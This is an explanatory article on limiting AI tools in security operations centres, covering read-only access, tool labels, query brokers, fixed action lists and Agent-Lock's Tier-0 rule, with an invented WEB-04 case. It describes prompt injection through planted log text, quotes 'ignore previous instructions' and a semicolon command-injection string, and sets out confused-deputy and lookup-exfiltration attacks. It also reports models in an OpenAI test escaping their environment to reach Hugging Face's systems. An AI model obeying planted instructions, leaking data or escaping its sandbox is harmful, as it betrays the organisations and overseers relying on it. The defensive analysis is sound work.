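# Controlling What AI Tools Can Do in Security Operations: Access Restrictions, Source Tags and Approval

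## How AI tools are used in security operations

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Since about 2023, some of these teams have used tools built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools explain log entries, write up incidents and propose responses, and some can also carry out a response. A wrong answer can lead to a customer being cut off or an intruder being left in place, so teams use controls to limit the harm. Read-only access lets a tool query data but not change any system. A short list of permitted actions restricts it to a few responses that the team has fixed in advance. A source tag labels a piece of evidence with its origin and, often, how far the team trusts it. An approval step requires a named person to accept a proposed action before it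 runs.

### From telemetry to containment

A SOC works from telemetry, the logs and event records that machines, networks and applications send to it. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the telemetry, makes it searchable and raises alerts. An alert is an automatic notice that some recorded activity may be an attack, for instance that a server has contacted an address on a list of suspicious ones. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software runs on individual machines, records their activity and can isolate a machine or stop a process.

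Hubbard, writing for the training organisation SANS, divides security operations into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats. Software does most of the collecting and detecting. People become involved at triage, when they quickly decide whether an alert deserves a closer look. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats.

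Analysts write their findings in a ticket, the shared record of the case that the next shift, the customer or the network engineers work from. If the threat looks real, the team moves to containment, which means any action that limits an attack, such as blocking an address, isolating a machine or disabling an account. This can be done by hand or by a playbook, a scripted sequence of response steps that runs when set conditions are met. Containment also causes disruption, which is greatest when the target is a Tier-0 asset, a system whose loss would disable identity or monitoring across the organisation. The standard example is a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network.

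Most alerts are false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 10,000 alerts contain about one attack, and a tool that mislabels 1% of the harmless alerts as malicious will raise about 100 false alarms. Nearly every alert the tool labels malicious will therefore be harmless.

According to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. Dropzone sells an AI agent that investigates alerts, so it has a reason to make the backlog look large, but people in the field have long complained about such backlogs.

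### Assistants, investigating agents and acting agents

An assistant answers an analyst's questions. The simplest kind is a chat window that isn't connected to the SOC's systems, so the analyst pastes in a command or a log line. Other assistants are built for particular SOC tasks. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and built assistants with its analysts. These assistants helped with tracing the root cause of an incident, working out which machines the company has, and writing log queries.

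An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. Each tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, such as a log query or a firewall change. An investigating agent starts work when an alert arrives, without waiting for a question. It plans some steps, queries the SIEM, looks up addresses and files in outside sources, and writes a report for an analyst to review. Dropzone's Brett Candon told ITPro that his company's agent runs in "a read-only, investigate-only mode" and has no privileges to change anything. Some products are both assistants and agents, including one that *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) documents in a working SOC.

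An acting agent runs the same loop, but some of its tool calls change systems or data. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports on a survey by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint in which teams that use or pilot agents gave them tasks such as blocking IP addresses and updating blacklists. The technical change that turns an investigating agent into an acting one can be as small as adding one permission, with the same model and instructions.

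Teams tend to take that step gradually, according to Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026). Most start with a tool that recommends actions for an analyst to approve. They let it act within set limits once it has a record of accurate conclusions on particular types of alert. This is an opinion piece that promotes the vendor Exaforce, and its main evidence is a single customer that cut its average investigation time by 95%. The gradual approach is plausible, but one customer's success doesn't show how common it is or how often it goes wrong.

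### How an output turns into an action

An AI assistant with no access to any system can still cause an address to be blocked if an analyst believes its output and acts on it. How an output leads to later actions depends on its form.

If a tool writes "malicious" into a field of the ticket, that value may be enough to make a playbook run. The playbook checks only the field, not the evidence for the verdict, so a verdict based on one old listing triggers the same block as one based on a confirmed infection. A severity score has a less visible effect because it sets the order of the queue. An alert with a low score may never be reviewed because nobody has time for it. Ndichu and colleagues list over-reliance on tools' severity scores among the habits that analysts develop when they face too many alerts, along with suppressing whole classes of alert.

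Of the outputs AI tools produce, prose is the one whose influence on security decisions is easiest to underrate. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview-style study of 25 SOC practitioners, most valued language models for repetitive tasks such as reporting and summarising threat intelligence, while a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. But analysts use these reports to make decisions, so a model that changes "may be linked to" to "linked to" in a summary can still influence the outcome. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, describes the risk as "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

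### An invented case: WEB-04

The following case is invented, and later sections continue it. On 28 November a company's server, WEB-04, connects to 203.0.113.7, an address reserved for examples. The SIEM checks the address against two threat feeds, which are published lists of addresses, files and other traces linked to attacks. Feed A lists the address as malicious, with a confidence of 60 out of 100 and a validity date of 14 November. Feed B also lists it. The SIEM raises an alert, and an AI tool reads both listings and the related web log, then proposes blocking the address.

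The two listings that appear at first to show a server talking to an attacker come from one source, because feed B copies feed A. Feed A's listing had also expired two weeks before the connection. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. An analyst without feed B's provenance would count two listings instead of one.

One field in the web log contains text that the remote party wrote. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in data that a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. The address also belongs to a shared hosting service, where many unrelated websites use a single address. One of the company's suppliers uses the same hosting, so blocking the address may also stop the supplier's traffic.

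The evidence is weaker than it looks in the alert, but this doesn't prove that the connection was harmless. An attacker can go on using an address after its listing expires, and WEB-04 may well be compromised, in which case waiting gives the intruder more time. An assistant shows the proposed block to an analyst as advice. An investigating agent might write "malicious, two sources" into the ticket, where a person or a playbook finds it. An acting agent with permission to change the firewall could block the address before anyone asks about the supplier.

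### A field study of early use

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how analysts used an AI assistant when they first had one. It analyses 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a firm that monitors other organisations' systems around the clock, and had volunteered after an announcement on the company's internal chat. The model had no access to the internet or to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data.

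Three researchers sorted the queries by task. Requests to explain, analyse or write commands made up 31%, typically phrased as "what does this do". Another 22% asked the model to write or polish text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 532 exchanges that went beyond a single question, three quarters had two or three queries. Use rose from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, but varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 fell into the low-use group.

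Singh and colleagues interpret the 4% as a sign that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decisions themselves. That may be right, but the set-up would probably have produced a low figure anyway. The model could not see the surrounding logs, so it had little basis for judging whether a command belonged to an attack, and analysts presumably knew this.

The model also gave judgements that analysts had not requested. Its explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and explained risks, according to the researchers, who read the answers for context but did not code them systematically. For example, an analyst who asks what a command does and learns that it tries to log in without a password has received something close to a verdict. The 4% therefore measures how often analysts asked for a judgement, not how often they received one.

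The researchers had no data on accuracy or speed, so it is unknown whether the answers were correct or whether triage became faster or better. eSentire also helped to fund the work. The study is still a useful early record of one SOC, one model and a group of volunteers. *AI cybersecurity study*, a notice from CSIRO, the Australian science agency that co-funded the research, describes a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts of their experience.

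### How many teams use agents

Surveys from 2026 put the share of security teams that use AI agents anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. The highest figure, which is also among the newest, comes from a poll by the startup Strike48 in the second half of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 74% of the 534 security and IT leaders polled in the UK, Canada and the US said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Strike48 sells a platform for security agents, so it stands to benefit if buyers think agents are already widely used.

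The two polls don't show how much of the apparent doubling is growth, because they surveyed different groups and used different wording. Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026), the source of the May figure, surveyed only 100 people, all of them chief information security officers, their deputies or security directors. If both groups were random samples, the May figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, far too small for chance to explain a 38-point rise. But the later poll reached a broader group, and "deployed" may be a looser test than "in production", the wording used in May.

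Other vendors got much lower results. Palmer reported in October that Flashpoint found 25% of teams actively using agents, another 20% running pilots and 20% with no plans to try them. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) gives 40% for AI in the SOC generally, with 56% still evaluating or piloting it. Dropzone's figure for AI in full production was 39%. These companies surveyed different people and asked different questions, so an average of their results would mean little.

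Crowley reports that 79% of respondents to the SANS survey use AI or machine learning tools of some kind, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Vendors' figures tend to merge these two measures. Most respondents use the tools individually, without governance or consistent checks on the output. SANS (2026) describes the sample as 444 analysts, administrators and managers, so these answers come largely from people closer to the work than the executives in Strike48's May survey. SANS also has commercial interests, since it sells training and its survey has sponsors.

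Security teams differ in how much they let agents do alone. In Strike48's later poll, 47% of teams had humans carry out actions or approve them beforehand, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% allowed high or full autonomy. Slightly more than half of these teams therefore let an agent take at least some actions without prior approval, although Infosecurity Magazine presents the 30% as a sign of mistrust. Securonix's *Human-Governed AI Emerges as the Preferred Model for UK Security Operations* (2026), a press release from another security vendor, reports more caution. In its four-country survey of 1,000 professionals, 53% of organisations favoured keeping a human in the loop, and only 13% of the UK respondents used fully autonomous AI without approval.

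Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) reports that 71% of the leaders in the May survey named unintended actions as a top concern. The company later asked what teams would need before trusting an agent with more autonomy. The most common answer was proven accuracy in their own environment (57%), followed by a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it (53%), and technical enforcement of the agent's limits rather than instructions to stay within them (46%).

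## Read-only access and its limits

A team can try to limit an AI tool to read-only access in four ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: an instruction in the prompt, a tool list without write functions, a credential without write rights, or a broker, which is a program that checks each query before running it. The differences between them show only when the model makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it.

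### Instructions in the prompt

A model reads an instruction such as "do not change any system" together with the alert and the logs. The instruction makes some tool calls less likely, but no other program checks the calls against it. If the model misreads its task and tries to change the firewall, the change goes through as long as the tool has permission to make it.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Suppose the text that the remote party left in WEB-04's web log contains an instruction for any AI tool that reads it to remove 203.0.113.7 from the company's watchlists. In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to other programs, point out that models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. The model now has conflicting instructions from the team and the log and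 may follow either, which is a good reason to want technical enforcement.

### Tool lists and read-only labels

Removing the write functions from the tool list is safer, because the client, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, then has no write function to run. If the list contains only a log search and an address lookup, and the model issues a call to block an address, the client returns an error, whether or not planted text prompted the call.

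The protection depends on what the remaining functions can do. A function that runs any command the model writes can delete files, whatever its name. A log search may also run under an account that can change the firewall, so a flaw in the search function could let an attacker change it too.

The team also needs to know which functions only read. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is the program that offers functions to the client, and since March 2025 its developer has been able to label each function. The `readOnlyHint` label indicates whether a function leaves its environment unchanged, and a client might use it to skip the confirmation dialog for functions that only read. Other labels indicate whether a function's changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it deals with outside parties.

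The label is a hint because the server's developer writes it and the protocol does not test it. The server runs the function, so a dishonest developer can label it read-only and still have it delete files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. According to Model Context Protocol, the designers decided to call every label a hint, treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted, and let each client decide how much weight to give a label. Under the stricter rule in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for C# programmers, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers.

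A SOC that writes its own server for its SIEM has more reason to trust the labels, though a developer can still add a write feature and forget to update the label. A client should treat a function without labels as able to make destructive changes. But many servers come without labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply this default.

In the protocol's latest revision, from 28 July 2026, a server's list of functions no longer varies from one connection to another, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A team that wants one assistant to see fewer functions must therefore shorten the list some other way, such as with a filter in the client. Each request now also carries the client's identity, according to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). In the announcement's example, that identity is only a name and version number supplied by the client, so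 a server would still need a credential to know who is asking.

### Credentials without write rights

When an AI tool has a read-only credential, the SIEM or firewall itself rejects any change the tool attempts, whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. The rejected request also leaves an error that the team can investigate.

One such permission is Microsoft's ThreatHunting.Read.All. According to *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026), a program needs it to send threat-hunting queries to Microsoft Defender XDR through the Microsoft Graph interface. Analysts write these queries in Kusto Query Language (KQL), where ordinary queries can only read data and changes require separate management commands. A tool with only this permission can't isolate a machine, but it may be able to read a great deal about a company's staff,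 because Defender's hunting feature covers machines, user identities, email and cloud services.

Some vendors build in read-only access, while others make it optional. Dropzone says it builds it in. GitHub, which is a code-hosting service and not a security product, offers a read-only mode that about 17% of users have enabled, according to Model Context Protocol. Buyers should therefore check which permissions a product requests during installation and whether read-only access is built in or optional.

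Credentials fail to limit a tool when they are too broad, when several tools share them, or when the tool can reach a more powerful credential. A capable model may also get around the software that enforces a limit. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet from their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. A tool that summarises alerts is far less likely to behave like this, but the incident is a reason to limit its network access as well as its credentials.

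### The joint government guidance

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to the release notice from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats privilege as a central concern, on the grounds that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The agencies recommend least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires.

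In one invented scenario, an organisation gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to its machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" in the same request. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

The agencies call a related pattern the "confused deputy," in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to do what they can't do directly. In their example, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log records a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection.

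If a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker who later takes over a component can keep using the old "allow" decision. The agencies therefore want a central policy check on every request and credentials that expire when the job is done. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges and keep agents in environments where they can't write to logs.

The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them, an approach that fits security operations particularly well. In a SOC, the reader could query the SIEM but not change the firewall, while the actuator could change the firewall but would not read raw logs, where attackers can plant text. The reader's findings would still influence the actuator, so the team would have to control what passes between them.

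The agencies' advice that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" is harder to apply. SOC telemetry is sensitive almost by definition, so a literal reading would rule out most investigating agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's later notice, dated 24 July, describes agents as a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders and recommends minimum permissions, with human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. This is easier for a SOC to follow. Neither document gives measurements of how well the controls work.

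### How a query broker works

A read-only credential prevents changes but does not limit what a tool reads within its permissions. A model can write a query that searches years of logs at great expense, names a table that does not exist, or returns private data that nobody needs. To address these problems, De La Cruz and colleagues propose a broker that decides whether a query runs after the model suggests and explains it.

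Suppose the analyst on the WEB-04 case wants to know which other machines have contacted 203.0.113.7. Under this design, the query would go through these steps:

1. The analyst opens a session, selects the case and an approved time window, and describes what they want to find out. The model turns this into a plan, which no system can execute directly.
2. The system retrieves the current schema, the description of which tables and columns exist. Supplying it to the model is called schema grounding, and it makes the model less likely to invent a column name.
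3. The system selects an approved template, a query that detection engineers have already written and tested. It fills in only the permitted blanks, here the address and the time window.
4. The broker runs a policy check on the result. It looks at who is asking, which data sources and sensitive fields the query uses, how far back it goes, how many rows it can return and what it may cost. The broker then approves the query, modifies it, rejects it or refers it to a person.
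5. A small program called an adapter sends the query to the SIEM under a read-only identity, an account that can't change anything.
6. The system puts the results into a common format, and the model explains them separately from the evidence. The analyst records whether they were useful.

If the model leaves out the time limit, the broker can reject the query or add one. If text in the web log causes the model to include every employee's email subjects in a query, the template has no blank for them and the policy check can refuse the field. A wrong value in one of the template's blanks is harder to catch. If the model enters 203.0.113.17 instead of 203.0.113.7, the query passes every check and returns a clean result for the wrong address.

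Templates also make the tool less flexible. De La Cruz and colleagues accept that a cautious broker may block too many legitimate queries, and suggest that teams use the rejections to find missing templates or badly written rules. The broker can also contain errors, so the read-only identity is still useful after the policy check has approved a query.

De La Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the broker works in a real SOC, so the case for it currently rests on its logic. Their paper presents a design and a plan for evaluating it. Its figures, such as 95% of queries matching the schema and 100% of planted unsafe requests blocked, are targets for a future test. The evaluation would compare the broker with analysts' own queries, a fixed query library and an AI tool without a broker, then remove one control at a time to see what each contributes.

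### A test of restricted log queries

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a simpler system with some of the same restrictions and evaluated its verdicts. One call to a language model selected the queries, a second summarised the results, and a third returned a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. The third call could also request one more round of investigation.

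In the first call, the model could choose up to four predefined queries, write one of its own in the database language SQL, and search text logs for keywords. Before running the model's own query, the software checked that it was a single `SELECT` statement, which reads data, on one permitted table. It also rejected queries containing keywords that could change data, and limited each SQL query to a set time window and at most five rows.

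The test data came from a public collection of simulated logs. One 30-minute sample covered an attack on a web server, including repeated attempts to guess a password, and the other came from the same server at a quiet time. The researchers invented an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". They ran four models 100 times on each sample, with these results:

| Model | Attack sample: "malicious" | Quiet sample: "benign" | Quiet sample: "uncertain" |
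|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 85% | 14% |

The models identified the attack in 370 of 400 runs and called it benign in seven. On the harmless sample, they gave the correct verdict in 226 of 400 runs and wrongly called the activity malicious in two. GPT-5-mini identified the attack in every run but gave an uncertain verdict in all 100 of its runs on the harmless sample, so an analyst would have had to review each one.

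For comparison, the researchers gave the same models only the alert and a short statistical overview of the logs. None of those 400 runs on the attack sample produced a "malicious" verdict. The paper's text describes these errors as benign verdicts, but its table shows that about two thirds were "uncertain", a reasonable answer to such a vague alert. The improvement therefore shows that the models did better with more log data, but not that they chose queries well, because the researchers did not compare them with a script that always runs the same predefined queries.

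The percentages also rest on two samples. Repeating a test 100 times on one attack measures how consistent a model is, but gives little idea of how it would handle a different attack. Two false alarms in 400 verdicts would amount to about 50 in 10,000 harmless alerts, but one quiet half-hour isn't enough to show whether that rate would hold.

The researchers also published no accuracy figures for the queries. They report only in general terms that the models retrieved relevant information. The software recorded whether each query ran and whether it returned any rows, but a query can do both and still answer the wrong question. The researchers did not test prompt injection either, and name it as a problem for future work.

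### What read-only access leaves open

In the WEB-04 case, suppose the AI tool's credential only lets it query data and fill in the ticket's severity field, so it can't change the firewall. Filling in the field is technically a write, but it is easy to overlook because an investigating tool has to record its findings somewhere. The tool reads the two threat-feed listings, wrongly treats them as independent sources and writes "high severity".

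A playbook runs whenever a ticket about an outside address reaches that level. It blocks 203.0.113.7 with its own firewall account, and the supplier on the same shared hosting service loses its connection. The AI tool stayed within its permissions. This is close to the confused deputy problem the agencies describe, except that the playbook takes the agent's role. The firewall log shows only the playbook's account, so whoever investigates the outage may not immediately trace it to the AI tool.

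De La Cruz and colleagues warn of this kind of error, in which low-confidence or expired threat listings determine severity. They propose checking each listing's source, confidence and validity date, and requiring other evidence to support it. Here, the date on feed A's listing would have been enough to raise doubt. A simpler precaution is to store the tool's severity rating in a field that no playbook reads. The team can also restrict the playbook to a short list of permitted actions or add an approval step.

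Read-only tools can also disclose data. An investigating agent may look up a web link in an outside service, and if the link contains a customer's email address or a password-reset code, the service receives that data too. A read-only credential does not prevent this disclosure because the lookup changes nothing in the company's systems.

An attacker can cause such a disclosure deliberately. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a tool that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a server that gave a model access to the calendar, and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. An investigating agent that can make outside lookups meets all three conditions. An attacker could plant an instruction in WEB-04's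 web log to add the names of internal machines to a web address the attacker controls and look it up. If the agent did so, the lookup itself would send the attacker those names.

The protocol's maintainers suggest blocking tools that contact outside parties once a session has accessed private data. In a SOC, this would stop nearly every lookup, since most investigations begin with private logs. A more practical rule would allow lookups only at a few chosen services and send them addresses and file fingerprints (short codes calculated from a file's contents) instead of full links or files. The network should enforce this rule, because the model could fail to follow it if it were only written in a prompt.

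Logs can contain secrets as well. Administrators sometimes type a password or an access key into a command, and EDR software records the whole line. An AI tool that reads that line may copy the secret into a ticket that many people can open. If the secret belongs to an account with write rights, anyone who finds it can make changes that the tool could not. De La Cruz and colleagues propose that the broker restrict sensitive fields and tailor the output to each user's role. This works best when the team knows which fields hold secrets, but free text such as command lines is difficult to filter.

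Finally, a person may act on a wrong finding. A sample output from Eilertsen and colleagues describes 286 failed logins from 127.0.0.1 and lists that address as an indicator of compromise, a possible sign of an intruder. But every machine uses 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so the address does not identify an attacker. An experienced analyst would probably notice the mistake, but a hurried one might add the address to a block list, which on individual machines could stop programs from communicating with each other. In another sample, the model recommended immediately resetting the affected user's password, which may be sensible but would lock that person out if the finding were wrong.

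A model with read-only access can still do harm by calling an attack benign. In the seven runs where a model did this, an analyst who trusted the result would have closed the ticket and left the intruder in place.

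## Allowing a few actions under fixed rules

A team may want an AI tool to do more than read, for instance to block an address overnight when no analyst is free. One way is to let the model propose a change and have ordinary code decide whether to run it. The code accepts only actions from a short list and checks each proposal against rules the team wrote beforehand. These rules stay the same even if text planted in a log changes what the model proposes.

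### From a proposal to a command

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind. Three of its four authors work for Clone Systems. The model reads an incident and returns an intent, which consists of an action's name and an argument specifying what to act on. The model never writes the command itself. The only allowed intents are to block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script that the system builds from a template. In the WEB-04 case, the model would return "block IP" with the argument 203.0.113.7.

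Code on a central server first rejects any intent that is not on the list, such as restarting the server. It then checks that the argument matches a strict pattern for its type. An address, for example, must be four numbers separated by dots. This check matters because an attacker can influence the argument. Suppose text in the web log leads the model to supply `203.0.113.7; delete-logs`. In many command languages a semicolon separates commands, so a program that pasted this text into a command would also run `delete-logs`. The code rejects the argument because the pattern does not allow semicolons.

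If the address is valid, the code inserts it into a template, a command that developers wrote in advance with a blank for the address. Linux, Windows and macOS each have their own template because their firewalls differ. The finished command must call a program on a permitted list, and the code scans the command for special characters and destructive patterns. A small program on the target machine runs the command only after it passes these checks. The system stores the command, the model's reasoning and the result with the incident.

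Two further limits control how often the system acts. A cooldown stops a rule from acting on the same target again until a set time has passed, and a ceiling caps the number of actions in each processing cycle. Without them, an attacker who triggered hundreds of alerts could make the system run hundreds of commands at once.

With these checks in place, an attacker who controls the log can influence only which listed action the model chooses and its target. The potential harm depends on which actions are listed. Quarantining a file, for example, stops the threat while preserving evidence that deletion would destroy. A short list also favours containment over repair. Koutidis and colleagues accept that installing patches or restoring old settings would need either a longer list or an approval step.

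### A live test with 54 alerts

The researchers connected the system to a test machine and staged three kinds of attack: guessing passwords, opening a reverse shell (a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the machine) and misusing a valid account. The attacks produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions in response, each 19 to 58 seconds after its alert. The system held all 41 for manual approval and ran none.

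On the password-guessing alerts, the model proposed blocking an address 36 times, with the right action and target each time. One of these alerts contained planted instructions, which didn't change the result. The model made only five proposals for the 28 alerts from the other two attacks, and none was fully right.

For the reverse shell, the model correctly proposed killing a process but took the target from a field in the alert's metadata instead of the process number in the log. Koutidis and colleagues say the argument check would have stopped this command because the value didn't fit the expected format. But if the field had held another process's number, the value would have had the right format and the command would have killed the wrong process.

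The expected response to the misused account was to disable the user. Instead, the model made four proposals to block the attacker's address, the most prominent item in the log. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a contained failure because blocking an address is on the list. But the proposals were well formed, so they would have run under automatic execution, and the attacker could have logged in to the same account from another address.

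The overall score of 36 out of 41 is therefore a poor measure of the model's judgement. A simple script that always blocked the most prominent address in the log would probably have scored about as well.

### Filtering text before the model reads it

The same system also sends each request through NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for screening a language model's inputs and outputs, to try to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. An input filter, itself a call to a language model, separates logs that describe an attack from logs that contain instructions to the reader. It lets through a record of a failed login unless the record also contains text such as "ignore previous instructions". An output filter checks the answer for personal data, internal addresses and similar details.

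Koutidis and colleagues tested the input filter on 200 hostile entries and 1,000 harmless log lines. Without the filter, the model recognised 50 of the hostile entries when asked to classify them, a recall of 25.0%. The filter raised recall to 94.5%, or 189 entries, but blocked one harmless line by mistake. Median latency rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because a request that passes the filter needs three model calls in sequence. The researchers consider this delay acceptable for incident response, where people already take minutes, but too long for checking logins as they happen.

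Having a smaller model screen the requests first and forward only the suspicious ones cut median latency to 0.18 seconds, but it also cut recall to 58.0%. Adding a fixed-pattern filter, which needs no model, raised the full system's recall only slightly, to 95.0%.

The test set poorly represents attacks on a SOC. For its 150 base entries, the researchers embedded prompts from three public jailbreak collections in web, system and login records. Most of these prompts are requests that a chatbot should refuse. The other 50 entries are disguised versions that use, for example, look-alike letters or encoded text. A false note that 203.0.113.7 belongs to an approved security scanner would look far more ordinary in a server log than a request for harmful content, and the results don't show how often the filter would catch such a note. The tests also left out instructions that an attacker spreads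 over several log lines.

The filter also creates a new risk. When it blocks a request, the main model never receives the alert, so an attacker could add an obvious instruction to the log to stop the AI tool from analysing the alert. The team should send blocked alerts to an analyst, since a planted instruction is a sign of an attack.

### Protecting the most important systems

The checks in this design cover the form of a command but not the importance of its target. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, which Addington presented at a workshop in February 2026, describes Agent-Lock, a prototype that adds a rule about the target's importance. Agent-Lock sits between an agent and the systems that carry out containment, and treats the agent as an untrusted operator.

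The agent must submit each proposal as a typed record, in which every field has a fixed name and format. In Addington's example, the action is to isolate a machine at 192.168.1.55, and the justification is that it regularly contacts an attacker's server. The record also gives a risk level, a plan for undoing the action and a list of preconditions. Each precondition names a source of evidence and a log entry that the code can look up. The model fills in the risk level and its confidence in the evidence, so a team shouldn't base the decision on those two values.

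Fixed rules then return one of three verdicts: allow, block or escalate to a person. They draw on registers of machines, user accounts, maintenance windows and approved changes. The central rule protects Tier-0 assets, such as domain controllers:

BLOCK if *a* ∈ *D* and target(*a*) ∈ *T*

Here *a* is the proposed action, *D* is the set of disruptive actions and *T* is the set of machines that the asset register labels Tier-0. Addington's examples of disruptive actions are isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing an access list.

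Addington proves that under this rule an attacker who manipulates a log record can't make the agent disrupt a Tier-0 asset. Suppose planted text leads the agent to conclude that a domain controller is mining cryptocurrency and to propose shutting it down. The verdict depends only on the type of action and the label of the target. A shutdown is in *D* and the domain controller is in *T*, so the verdict is "block" whatever the log contains. Agent-Lock runs an action only if the verdict is "allow", so it does not carry out the shutdown.

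The proof holds by construction, because the rule already forbids the result that the proof excludes. No wording in a log can get around the rule, but the proof still depends on its assumptions. Addington assumes that the attacker manipulates at most one log record per decision. This restriction isn't really needed, because even a thousand forged records would leave the verdict unchanged as long as the attacker can't alter the register or the code.

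The rule depends most on the register labeling every Tier-0 asset correctly. If an administrator turns an ordinary server into a domain controller and the register still lists it as Tier-2, the rule doesn't apply and the agent may be able to shut it down. The prototype copies the register every hour and caches labels for up to 60 minutes, so a corrected label might not take effect for almost two hours.

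A machine that is missing from the register is less of a danger, because Agent-Lock treats it as Tier-0. This is the safe choice, but in organisations with poor records it would prevent the agent from isolating many ordinary infected laptops. Many networks also reassign IP addresses, so a rule that looks up 192.168.1.55 may find the label of the machine that used the address yesterday.

The proof also assumes that each action does only what the system expects of it. Addington does not name blocking an address among the disruptive actions, but an internal firewall block on a domain controller's address could cut it off from everyone who needs to log in, even though nobody isolated the machine or shut it down. The paper's sample code is narrower still and applies the Tier-0 rule only to isolation and shutdown. A team that adopts the design should make its own list of disruptive actions.

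### Budgets and reachability

A series of small actions can do as much damage as one large one. For example, isolating 400 laptops in an hour can close an office, even though isolating one is minor. Agent-Lock therefore includes budgets, which limit the number of disruptive actions for each machine or account in a given period. Under another of the paper's rules, the system escalates to a person if an agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds.

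A limit on the number of actions in one short period is easy to stay under. At three actions a minute, an agent could take 180 in an hour without reaching the limit, so a team would want hourly and daily limits as well. The short-period limit also doesn't stop the attack that Addington uses to motivate it, because that attack has only two steps. The agent kills the monitoring program on a machine and then makes a harmful change to an access list.

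A separate check on reachability is better suited to this kind of sequence. The system keeps a map of the connections that the SOC needs, such as those to its log collectors, its EDR servers and the service that verifies logins. Before running an action, it predicts how the map would change and blocks any sequence that would cut off one of these systems. For example, an agent trying to stop an attacker from smuggling data through the company's name server might block the server, which would stop the attack but also take down most of the network. If the map shows that the SOC depends on that server, the check prevents the block. Like the Tier-0 rule, the check depends on someone keeping its records current.

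### Results on 50 synthetic cases

Addington tested only the part of Agent-Lock that validates individual proposals, so the budgets and the reachability check remain untested. The test used 50 cases, each run five times. Addington took the network data from Bot-IoT, a public collection of simulated attacks, and placed it in invented alert records. Twenty cases were real threats, 15 were unusual but harmless, 10 contained planted instructions, and five contained forged logs that implicated the company's own systems.

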